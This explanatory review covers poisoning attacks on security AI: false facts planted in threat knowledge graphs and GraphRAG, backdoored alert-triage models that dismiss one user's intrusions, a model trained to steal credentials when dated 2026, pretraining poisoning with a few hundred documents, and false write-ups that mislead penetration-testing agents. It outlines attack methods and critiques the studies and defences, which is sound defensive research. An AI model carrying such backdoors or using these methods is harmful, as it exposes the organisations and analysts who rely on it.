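If a report with one altered fact passes such a vote, the fact may end up in a knowledge graph, where it can affect answers to questions that don't mention it. The GPT-2 experiment showed only the direct effect, in which a query about the SolarWinds hack returned the false facts about it. Threat hunters, who search a network for intruders that no alarm has caught, usually need to combine several facts. They might notice odd behaviour on a computer and want to know which malware causes it, which flaw that malware exploits and which update fixes the flaw. If one of those facts is false, they can end up with the wrong update.

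In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) tested poisoning on a knowledge graph of nearly a million facts. After they added 100 false facts, the system listed the attacker's chosen answer among its top five for more than half of the targeted questions.

### Following several relations at once

A database can answer a threat hunter's question by following recorded links one after another. But real knowledge graphs lack many links, and an exact search stops at the first gap. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the size of the question.

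Many knowledge-graph systems give each entity a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map, and treat each relation as a way of moving between points. Training adjusts the numbers until the relation in each known fact leads from the first entity to a point near the second. To answer a question, the system starts at the entity named in the question, applies the relations in order and ranks the possible answers by how close they are to the point it reaches. It can often find an answer even when the graph is missing a link, because similar entities tend to have similar vectors.

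Take an invented graph with six entities: the GreyHeron malware, three software flaws and two updates. It contains four facts:

- (GreyHeron, exploits, Flaw A)
- (Flaw A, has fix, Update 1)
- (Flaw B, has fix, Update 1)
- (Flaw C, has fix, Update 2)

Picture the malware, the flaws and the updates in three columns from left to right. Both relations move one column to the right without changing height, so training tries to put linked entities at similar heights. Suppose it produces these:

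| Column | Heights |
|---|---|
| Malware | GreyHeron 2 |
| Flaws | Flaw A 2, Flaw B 0, Flaw C 6 |
| Updates | Update 1 at 1, Update 2 at 6 |

Update 1 is halfway between the two flaws it fixes. To find the update for the flaw GreyHeron exploits, the system starts at height 2 and moves two columns to the right. It ends 1 away from Update 1 and 4 away from Update 2, so it correctly answers Update 1.

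Now an attacker adds one false fact (GreyHeron, exploits, Flaw C). When the system retrains, GreyHeron has to be close to both Flaw A at height 2 and Flaw C at height 6. If everything else stays in place, the best compromise is height 4. From there the system arrives 3 away from Update 1 and 2 away from Update 2, so it recommends Update 2, which leaves Flaw A open.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
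|---|---|---|
| Which update fixes the flaw GreyHeron exploits? | Update 1 | Update 2 |
| Which update fixes Flaw A? | Update 1 | Update 1 |
| Which update fixes Flaw B? | Update 1 | Update 1 |
| Which update fixes Flaw C? | Update 2 | Update 2 |

Suppose analysts ask 1,000 questions, ten of them about the update for GreyHeron, and the system used to answer them all correctly. It now gets those ten wrong, but its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, which nobody is likely to notice. The one clue is that Flaw A and Flaw C now tie when an analyst asks which flaw GreyHeron exploits, but analysts can't see the tie if the system shows only its final answer.

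One false fact has so much influence here because it is half of what the graph contains about GreyHeron. For well-documented malware, many true facts would keep a false one from moving the vector much. The graph has few facts about new malware, which is the kind hunters most need to ask about.

The system that Xi and colleagues attacked works on the same principle, but with 300 dimensions and small neural networks instead of fixed steps. It represents a question as a region rather than a point, since a question can have several answers. It can also combine conditions. In one of their examples, an analyst asks how to deal with malware that targets BusyBox, a toolkit found on many small Linux devices, and overwhelms services with traffic (a DDoS attack). The system finds the region for each condition, and the overlap leads to the malware Mirai. One more step leads to the remedy, resetting the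 device's credentials.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Xi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows much of the graph but little about the system that uses it. Threat graphs draw heavily on public sources, so an outsider can build a partial copy. In the threat-hunting tests, this copy shared 70% of its facts with the real graph. The attacker also knows what type of vectors the system uses, but not the exact design of its networks or its training questions. With this knowledge, the attacker trains a substitute system and uses it to plan the attack.

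One way to attack the graph is to add false facts, for instance by publishing reports that its owner will collect. The false facts change the vectors, so they affect everyone who asks a related question until the owner removes them and retrains.

The other way is to alter the analyst's question, using what the researchers call bait evidence. A malware author can't edit the question directly but can give the malware an extra behaviour, which the analyst may observe and include. For example, BrickerBot permanently disables devices, and resetting credentials doesn't help against it. If its author adds a behaviour typical of other malware, the analyst's question may shift towards malware that is usually remedied by a credential reset. Bait is a form of evasion rather than data poisoning, because the graph stays intact and questions without the bait get the same answers as before.

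To choose the false facts, the attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible:

average distance from targeted questions to the chosen answer + λ × average distance from other questions to their correct answers

The attacker minimises a sum of two parts, one that makes the attack work and one that keeps it hidden, with λ setting how much weight the attacker gives to hiding it. This produces ideal positions for the entities around the target, and the attacker then looks for facts that would move them there. Each fact has to link two kinds of entity that the graph already links in that way, such as a type of attack and a piece of malware, so a check of the graph's format won't reject it.

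### Ranking quality before and after

The researchers built their cybersecurity graph from the CVE list, ATT&CK and the US National Vulnerability Database. It had 178,000 entities, 23 types of relation and 996,000 facts, so adding 100 false facts increased its size by about 0.01%.

The attack targeted questions about flaws in Google Chrome. Some were about which flaw best fitted the evidence, and others were about the remedy. One version of the attack was meant to promote a chosen answer that the clean system ranked low, and another was meant to produce any wrong answer. The table gives the share of targeted questions for which the relevant answer was among the system's first five.

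| Attack | Chosen answer, flaw questions | Chosen answer, remedy questions | Correct answer, flaw questions | Correct answer, remedy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% | 98% | 91% |
| Up to 100 false facts | 55% | 59% | 72% | 61% |
| Up to two pieces of bait | 63% | 70% | 22% | 11% |
| Both | 71% | 72% | 6% | 6% |

The researchers also measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. False facts alone raised the chosen answer's score from 0.04 to 0.39 on flaw questions and from 0.04 to 0.41 on remedy questions. The chosen answer therefore came first in at most 39% of flaw questions and 41% of remedy questions, so an analyst who reads only the top result would see it less often than the table suggests.

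When the attacker sought only to cause a wrong answer, rather than a specific one, false facts lowered the correct answer's score from 0.91 to 0.58 on questions about flaws and from 0.72 to 0.29 on questions about remedies.

The poisoning hardly affected results for questions unrelated to Chrome. When false facts promoted the attacker's chosen answer, the share of these questions with a correct answer in the top five fell from 100% to 99% for flaws and from 99% to 97% for remedies. A team that tested its system only with ordinary questions would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

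The choice of facts mattered more than their number. The researchers adapted two older attacks with the same limit of 100 facts, and the better one got the chosen answer into the top five for only 12% of questions about flaws. Neither affected questions about remedies. The combined attack worked less well with 200 added facts than with 100, perhaps because the false facts interfered with one another. Someone who publishes a hundred false claims about Chrome without selecting them carefully is therefore unlikely to get similar results.

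The attacker also needs a good copy of the system. The attack became much weaker when the copied graph shared less than half of its facts with the real one. When the copy used a different type of vector and a different method of reasoning from the real system, 100 false facts increased the chosen answer's share by 14 points instead of 50 on flaw questions, and by 22 points instead of 55 on remedy questions. Xi and colleagues count this as evidence that the attack transfers between systems, but the attack lost most of its effect when it used only false facts.

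Questions with more conditions were harder to manipulate, because each condition limits the possible answers. An analyst who includes several independent observations is therefore better protected, as long as none of them is bait. Missing knowledge gave less protection than added conditions did. The researchers deleted a quarter of the CVE entries to imitate flaws too new to be in the graph, then asked for remedies related to them. False facts still put the attacker's chosen remedy among the first five answers about half the time.

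### How realistic the test was

Bait did better than false facts in every threat-hunting test, but the researchers gave it an advantage by tailoring it to each question. Under their own assumptions, the attacker can't know what analysts will ask, so a real malware author would have to guess. The added behaviour would also have to work in a real program, which the researchers list as a limitation.

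The researchers added the false facts directly to the graph, which would be harder for a real attacker. They argue that this is realistic for cybersecurity, where graphs must quickly take in reports from open sources. But the graph in the test came from three curated catalogues, and an outsider can't simply add an entry to ATT&CK. The experiment shows the effect of 100 well-chosen false facts that are already in the graph. It doesn't show how many fake reports an attacker would need to get them there.

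The harm is also hard to judge from the target answers the researchers chose. For remedy questions, the target answer was "download new Chrome release", which is sensible advice for many Chrome flaws. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), an earlier version of the work, has a more worrying case, in which the attacker steers questions about Android towards one flaw, CVE-2021-0471. An analyst who believed that answer might spend hours on a flaw the intruder never used. Neither version measured whether analysts missed an intrusion.

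### Filtering facts and training on altered questions

False facts may fit badly with the facts around them, so Xi and colleagues tried scoring every fact for fit and deleting those with the lowest scores. The score measured how close a fact's relation led from its first entity to its second.

| Share of facts removed | Correct answer in first five, untargeted flaw questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
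| 10% | 93% |
| 30% | 72% |

Going from 10% to 30% reduced the false facts' success by 23 percentage points, but it also lowered the system's own accuracy by 21 points. Success fell less for the attack that combined false facts with bait, because the bait still worked.

The filter removes 10% of the graph, or 99,600 facts. At most 100 of these can be false, so at least 99.9% of the removed facts are true. The filter may also miss false facts, because the attacker uses the same kind of score to choose them and keeps the ones that fit best. A rare but genuine fact about a new threat could easily fit worse.

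For the other defence, the researchers added questions containing bait to the training data, together with the correct answers. This made it harder for an attacker to promote a chosen answer, especially when the training questions contained more bait than the attacker used. It helped much less when the attacker wanted any wrong answer, and it can't stop an attack that uses only false facts. The researchers don't report how this training affected accuracy.

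### When a language model builds the graph

An attacker doesn't need direct access to poison a graph that a language model builds from published text. Microsoft's GraphRAG builds such a graph by cutting documents into chunks and having a language model extract the entities and relations from each. It then summarises the information about each entity, groups closely connected entities into communities and summarises those too. To answer a question about a particular threat, it finds the most relevant entities, follows their relations and gives the language model the related facts, summaries and original passages.

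Threat hunters have a good reason to use knowledge graphs. In *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026) had a language model write hunting plans from a report on the hacking group APT28, using either GraphRAG or ordinary RAG. If the attackers replaced every address, domain and file hash in the report, all the detections in the GraphRAG plan would still work, compared with 29% of those in the ordinary RAG plan. GraphRAG plans for nine reports also tended to rely on the attackers' behaviour, although a language model did the grading and the wording of the instructions mattered almost as much as the graph. This durability could be a drawback if the report is poisoned, because a false claim about a group's habits can stay in a hunting plan for months.

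In *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), Liang and colleagues first tried an existing attack called PoisonedRAG, which plants texts that closely match one question and state a wrong answer. On their cybersecurity data, it succeeded 97.4% of the time against ordinary RAG, and still succeeded 68.4% of the time against GraphRAG and 63.2% against LightRAG, a simpler graph-based system. Ordinary RAG fetches the planted text because it resembles the question, but in a graph the false claim has to compete with the true relations around it. According to *KEPo* (2026), texts from such attacks tend to form isolated fragments that rank low in a search.

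The graph also gives an attacker a new advantage, because many questions can depend on one relation. One of Liang and colleagues' examples involves Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Questions about how to mitigate and how to detect the technique it uses both rely on the link between Stuxnet and that technique, so replacing the link with a false one makes both answers wrong. The researchers' attack looks for such shared relations, writes a text that asserts a false alternative, and adds supporting relations so that the alternative is well connected.

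They tested the attack on an ATT&CK-based dataset, with GPT-4o as the language model. It succeeded on 96.4% of the targeted questions, and each poisoned relation affected an average of 2.3 of them. The attack needed 116.5 tokens of planted text per question, fewer than 100 English words. Accuracy on clean questions was 100%, so average accuracy would again have hidden the attack.

The dataset is small, with 2,500 entities and 986 relations, or about 0.4 relations per entity. The graph that Xi and colleagues used has more than five facts per entity. A false relation competes with fewer true ones in a sparse graph, so the attack might do worse in a denser one. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might detect more contradictions. But the newer model would have less knowledge to check the false text against if the text described malware that appeared after its training.

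Later attacks focus on how a claim connects to the rest of the graph. *KEPo* describes texts that invent a history leading from a known fact to a false one, so that the false one looks like an update. Threat intelligence may be especially vulnerable because threat groups do change their tools and vendors do replace faulty patches.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *LogicPoison*) swap names for others of the same type, which breaks the links the system needs for a chain of reasoning. A sentence that names the wrong malware is false however natural it sounds, though they contrast their method with injecting false content. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports an attack that changed less than 0.05% of the text and cut accuracy from 95% to 50%. A team that tests its system regularly would notice such a drop. The same paper's targeted attack, which controlled specific answers more than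 93% of the time, would be harder to see. An outsider would struggle to make either kind of edit on a vendor's own website, but could publish an altered copy of a report.

Liang and colleagues tried several defences, including rewording the question, letting the model draw on its own knowledge, checking answers for consistency and looking for text with unusual perplexity. They also scored material for trustworthiness, an idea related to the provenance records that some security graphs keep. On MuSiQue, a set of general questions that take several steps to answer, the trust scores reduced the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%.

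## Poisoned language models that sort and explain security alerts

Most analysts, unlike threat hunters, start from a queue of alerts, and it holds more than they can investigate. Some teams let a language model read the queue first, dismiss the harmless alerts and explain the rest. If an attacker can make the model dismiss the alert for a real intrusion, analysts can miss that intrusion even though a detector caught it.

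In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) poisoned the training data of two language models. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from one chosen user, but they may have been dismissing all alerts.

### Training a model to label alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen turned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, into classifiers by limiting them to two outputs, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled alerts. Each alert contained a user's name and reported a suspicious process on a computer, such as the password-stealing tool Mimikatz.

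For each alert, training calculates a loss and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the alert's label)

If the label is "malicious" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1.

The poison consisted of malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign. Training can reduce the loss on these alerts either by teaching the model an exception for Alice or by making it more likely to call any alert benign. Only the exception gives an attacker a backdoor that is hard to notice.

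### What happened to Alice's alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team at a critical-infrastructure operator that can discard about 90% of its alerts. The team replaces the language model that sorts them with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark but has been poisoned.

The clean dataset had 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts, all synthetic, and the researchers used nine-tenths of them for training. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts from Alice. They mislabeled 100 of these and added them to the clean dataset, and kept the other 100 for testing.

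| Model | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Llama, clean training data | 96% | 20% |
| Qwen3, clean training data | 86% | 71% |
| Llama, poisoned training data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3, poisoned training data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoning created a perfect backdoor in models that still looked more than four times as accurate as the originals.

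### A hidden exception or a general drift

Of the 1,000 alerts, 850 were benign, so a model that called every alert benign would be about 85% accurate. The poisoned models scored slightly lower, so their accuracy is no evidence that they could still recognise a malicious alert from anyone.

The accuracy figures make a general drift toward benign verdicts look likely. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 called all of Alice's alerts malicious. If it did the same with every alert in the validation set, its 17.3% accuracy means that 17.3% of the alerts were malicious and 82.7% were benign. A model that called every alert benign would then score 82.7%, as both poisoned models did.

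This isn't proof, because a model that caught ten malicious alerts and raised ten false alarms would get the same score. But for that to explain the results, two different models would each have had to balance their errors exactly. The size of the validation set is also unclear, because one-tenth of 1,000 alerts is 100, and a model can't classify exactly 82.7% of 100 alerts correctly. A set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious, would fit all six accuracy scores.

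The clean Qwen3 model gives a further reason for doubt, because it missed 71% of Alice's alerts without being trained on anything false about her. The poison therefore added at most 29 percentage points to Qwen3's miss rate, compared with 80 for Llama. Karlsen and Eilertsen suggest that her alerts were inherently difficult for the model to classify. A simpler explanation is that it missed most malicious alerts from everyone, since its accuracy of 86% was barely better than labelling every alert benign would have achieved.

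The paper doesn't report what share of other users' malicious alerts the poisoned models missed. The researchers could measure this, and settle the matter, by rerunning Alice's 100 test alerts with only the name changed.

| Explanation | Alice's alerts missed | Same alerts under other names missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden exception for Alice | 100% | About as many as with clean training |
| Everything called benign | 100% | 100% |
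| Reported result | 100% | Not reported |

If the model dismissed the renamed alerts too, the researchers could test why by training another model with the same 100 wrong labels spread over many names. If that model also labeled everything benign, the wrong labels alone would explain the result.

The answer matters because a general drift is much easier to discover. The hypothetical team spent months checking that its old model missed hardly any real threats. A model that calls everything benign would fail that check at the first malicious alert, but one that makes an exception only for Alice would pass unless a test alert contained her name.

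### Backdoors that stay hidden

Other researchers have shown that a small model can learn such an exception. They usually report the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger, and clean accuracy, which is how often it answers ordinary inputs correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates both with a model that answers questions about capital cities.

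In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to run software commands for a user and, if the system date was in 2026, to add a command that stole the user's credentials. The poisoned model stole credentials on 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and 0.3% of the others. A model trained only on the clean examples never stole credentials, and its accuracy on ordinary requests was 87.7%, compared with 88.0% for the poisoned model.

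They also found that such attacks often fail by causing a general drift. In 161 training runs, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

Karlsen and Eilertsen's 100 poisoned examples may have been enough despite the minimum of 750, because choosing between two labels is probably easier to learn than adding a command. The number needed also varies within a single study. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which examines backdoors in models that do well on benchmarks, 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios and below 8% in others.

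Pallakonda and colleagues used a monitor that checked commands before they ran. It caught every malicious command, but these were all the same command. Such a monitor is little help with a model that sorts alerts, because the harmful output is the word "benign", which is the right answer for most alerts.

A company can instead test the model on known malicious alerts, running each one under every employee's name. With 5,000 employees and 20 alerts, that takes 100,000 short classifications, which is feasible for a small model on the company's own computers. The test would miss a trigger in another part of the alert, such as a file name, which an outsider may find easier to control than Alice's account. Replacing names with placeholders before the model reads the alert would disable a name trigger, but it would also hide whether the user was an administrator with a good reason to run an unusual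 tool.

### Altered descriptions behind the explanations

An attacker can change the text given to a language model without altering the model itself. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) tests this on a system that protects internet-connected devices. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, first identifies the type of attack from network traffic. The system then retrieves a description of that attack and details of the device. Finally, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, explains the attack and recommends countermeasures.

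The researchers wanted to change the descriptions just enough to mislead ChatGPT. They could not see inside it, so they built a substitute. They had another OpenAI model write 30 paraphrases of each of 18 attack descriptions and used these to train BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to name the attack from its description. BERT named the correct attack for 97% of 108 test descriptions.

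A program called TextFooler then found the words in each original description that most affected BERT's answer. It replaced them one by one with words of similar meaning until BERT misclassified the attack. For port scanning, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services, five replacements, including "interface" for "port", were enough to make BERT classify the description as vulnerability scanning. The researchers replaced the originals in the collection with the altered descriptions.

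The researchers scored ChatGPT's answers out of ten, with three points for analysing the attack, three for the countermeasures, two for technical depth and two for clarity. They also used eight language models as judges.

The researchers' score for the model's answer about port scanning fell from 10 to 8 after the attack. The answer no longer explicitly linked the traffic to port scanning, left out a tool made to detect such scans, and gave incomplete instructions for some countermeasures. But it still identified the traffic as network probing and included advice to block unusual scans and limit connection attempts, so an analyst who followed it would have been reasonably well protected.

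The average fall across all attack types was smaller:

| Dataset | Scored by | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Judge models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Judge models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

Ikbarieh and colleagues themselves call these falls of 6% to 13% limited. One likely reason is that ChatGPT still received the traffic data and the random forest's correct name for the attack, so it could largely ignore an odd description.

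Even this small effect may not all come from the attack. A language model's answers can vary in completeness from run to run, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied when the same question was repeated with the original description. The researchers also didn't test harmless rewording, although they already had 30 paraphrases of each description. The judges saw both answers together, with the pre-attack answer first, so a preference for the first answer could have widened the gap.

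The experiment did not measure detection. The random forest does not use the descriptions, so it catches exactly as many attacks after the poisoning as before. The attacker also needs permission to replace entries in the system's collection, and getting it is harder than publishing a false report.

### When retrieved records decide the verdict

Retrieval poisoning can affect detection if the language model makes the decision itself. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues built such a system in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). A small language model receives a description of some network traffic and retrieves the five most similar records from a collection of 2,000. Each record is labelled either "benign" or as one of nine types of attack, and the model uses these records to label the new traffic.

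The researchers poisoned the collection with records of real attacks relabelled as benign. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten classes, on 499 test cases. They chose macro-F1 because 97.47% of the traffic in the full dataset is benign, so a model that never raised an alarm would be 97.47% accurate.

| Poisoned records added, as a share of the collection | Macro-F1 without defence | Macro-F1 with defence |
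|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Adding one or two poisoned records changed nothing, probably because the model also received several unpoisoned ones. Reducing the score by 38% took 600 poisoned records.

The defence moves a record down the list if its content looks more like another class than like its label. This is a reasonable way to counter the poisoning, since a relabelled attack still looks like an attack. But from 5% poison upwards, the system did slightly worse with the defence than without it, apparently because reordering the list also pushed out useful honest records. Apurba and colleagues report that at 30% poison, the system kept 57% of the clean score with the defence and 62% without it.

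The system was weak even without an attack. On the same test cases, XGBoost, a conventional classifier that doesn't use retrieval, had a macro-F1 of 0.678. A team could therefore leave the verdict to a conventional classifier and use the language model only to explain it, as in the system that Ikbarieh and colleagues attacked.

### Why 250 documents were enough for a backdoor

Karlsen and Eilertsen warn that attackers could also poison the huge datasets that companies use to train their largest models. They cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

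Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random words or word fragments. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

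The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises when text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and in the poisoned models it rose by more than 200.

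Clean training text probably does little to counteract the backdoor, because the trigger hardly ever appears in it, leaving few or no examples of the trigger followed by sensible text. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, including the poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of Karlsen and Eilertsen's two models, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused most requests that had no trigger or had a similar phrase in its place. Testing names similar to Alice's would show how narrow her exception was, if there was one.

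### Why a false threat fact is harder to plant

The figure of 250 documents applies to training a model to write gibberish after a rare phrase. A false claim about a hacking group has no such trigger and must compete with true reports about the group. It causes harm only if it changes a decision.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on invented documents that supported a false claim. It typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant the claim, and more if the claim was implausible. As in a knowledge graph, a false claim about new malware might therefore be easier to plant than one about a well-known group. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues, who trained new models instead of changing a finished one. The documents' apparent credibility made little difference,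 as they worked about as well with invented institutions as with famous ones.

A model can also repeat a false fact without acting on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then used the models' answers to seven yes-or-no questions to pick the capital from eight cities. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after training on true statements.

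Asking a model directly can also fail to reveal the damage. In one small model given 500 false statements per capital, 63 choices switched from the true capital to the false one, but in 26 of those cases the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. A team checking whether false reports have affected its alert sorting therefore has to test the model's verdicts on alerts as well as its answers to direct questions about threats.

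Later training can weaken the poison too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned a model with 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over a competitor. The preference rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. They also estimated that planted comments would reach a training dataset from 0.13% of web pages, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in.

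Some backdoors survive this later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one that made a model run a malicious command. With a rare phrase as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the finished model ran the command on only 1.4% of test requests, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 documents, the rate was 10.5%. The same share of poison gave a rate of 92.7% when the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path. Such a path, like Alice's name in an alert, comes from the victim's own data, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything once the model is in use.

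## Security agents that retrieve one false write-up

Poisoning a model during training usually takes hundreds or thousands of documents, but a single false document can mislead a model that looks things up while it works. Some security teams use AI agents to test whether attackers could break into a system. These agents are language models that plan a task, search for information and run commands on their own. If an agent reads a false report that an attack doesn't work, it may stop trying that attack and miss a real weakness.

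In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), Park, Choi and Nam planted false write-ups where security agents would find them. The agents almost always followed a false claim they could not check, but almost never followed one that the program's source code contradicted.

### What counts as adoption

The agents searched a collection of 8,651 write-ups, in which people explain how they exploited a flaw or solved a hacking exercise. The agents ran on Claude, GPT and Gemini models and worked on 11 tasks from Dreamhack, a website for practising hacking. The researchers took 30 to 60 minutes to produce each false write-up.

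The main measure is the adoption rate, the share of runs in which an agent builds the false claim into its plan. This is stricter than counting wrong answers because it requires the agent's behaviour to change. Some agents dismissed a real flaw, some pursued one that didn't exist, and others chose the right flaw but attacked it the wrong way.

The rate also depends on how the text reaches the agent. An experimenter who hands it over measures only whether the agent believes it. If the agent has to search, the attack needs two things to happen:

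success rate = P(agent retrieves the text) × P(agent adopts it after retrieving it)

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) gives retrieval and citation rates for agents that search the web and write reports. The agents retrieved a short text added to one popular page in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic, and 38% to 51% of the reports cited it. If the two low figures belong together and so do the two high ones, about a third of the runs that retrieved the text produced reports that didn't cite it.

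Searching can also make an agent easier to deceive. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 business questions that they could answer by combining several records, then added one false summary that stated a wrong answer directly. GPT-5.4 answered 91 questions correctly when it received all the records together with the false summary, but only 12 when it had to search for them. In every search run, it found both the summary and at least one true record. But it made 4.5 searches on average, compared with 7.1 without the false summary, so it often stopped before it had the records it needed.

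### Three kinds of claim

Park and colleagues say their results depend on what an agent can use to refute a claim. Suppose an agent is examining the source code of a small online shop and finds a write-up about it. The three claims below are invented and harmless.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | Adoption in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable in the code | The login page locks an account after five wrong passwords | The login code, which doesn't count attempts | Near zero |
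| Checkable from the model's knowledge | Nobody has ever found two files with the same MD5 hash | The model's knowledge that researchers have produced such pairs | Varies by model |
| Dependent on runtime behaviour | The shop's live server closes every connection after 30 seconds | A test on the live server | Nearly universal |

The formal definition uses the claim *c*, the files and other material in front of the agent *S*, and the model's own knowledge *K*:

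- Level 1: *S* is enough to confirm or refute *c*.
- Level 2: *S* is not enough, but *K* is enough to judge whether *c* is plausible.
- Level 3: neither is enough.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and the same claim can have different levels for different agents. An agent that is given the live server's settings can check the 30-second claim by reading them. A newer model may also have information that an older one lacked. The researchers use the term "verification boundary" for the line between what an agent can and can't challenge.

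### Eleven real vulnerabilities

Exercises are artificial, so the researchers also wrote false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities and tested them on Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the claims described a protection that would supposedly stop the attack.

| Vulnerabilities | Software | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-documented ones | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0% |
| Seven recent ones, with claims about runtime behaviour | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | 100% |
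| One recent one that the model could judge from its own knowledge | Redis | 0% |

All 11 have severity scores of at least 8.8 out of 10, so severity doesn't explain the difference. An earlier model had adopted the claim about Redis, a database, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing background knowledge of how Redis isolates the scripts users run in it.

Seven out of seven is a striking result, but the sample is small. If agents adopted such claims only two-thirds of the time, about 6% of experiments of this size would still produce seven out of seven.

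### What a false "not exploitable" would mean

An agent that fails a hacking exercise harms nobody, but a mistake by a defender's agent can do harm. When a scanner reports that a company's program contains a component with a known flaw, the agent often has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in that program. If it wrongly decides that the program is not affected, the team may leave the vulnerable version running. The company may also pass the verdict to customers in VEX, a machine-readable format for such statements, and they may then ignore the flaw too.

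Agents make this mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 such cases from real software projects, of which security experts judged 22 to be affected. Opus 4.6 missed between two and three of the 22 on average (87.9% recall), while GPT-5.5 missed six. An agent would miss all 22 if a false write-up existed for every flaw and it accepted them all, though an attacker who wants to break into one company needs only one of those errors.

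A wrong answer of "not affected" is hard to notice because that answer was correct in the other 53 cases. A model's wrong "benign" label on an alert is hard to notice for the same reason, since "benign" is the most common correct label.

CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the SharePoint flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It later added the flaw in n8n, a tool for automating office work, and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the update, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*. An agent that checks the list can reject a false claim that a listed flaw is not exploitable. But CISA adds a flaw only when there is evidence of exploitation, which is too late to protect the first victims.

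### The first two days of React2Shell

Reliable information about a new vulnerability may be scarce. One example is the React flaw among the seven, which became known as React2Shell. It let attackers run their own code on some of the servers that use React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The vendors disclosed the flaw and released an update on 3 December 2025, but withheld the technical details to give people time to install the update.

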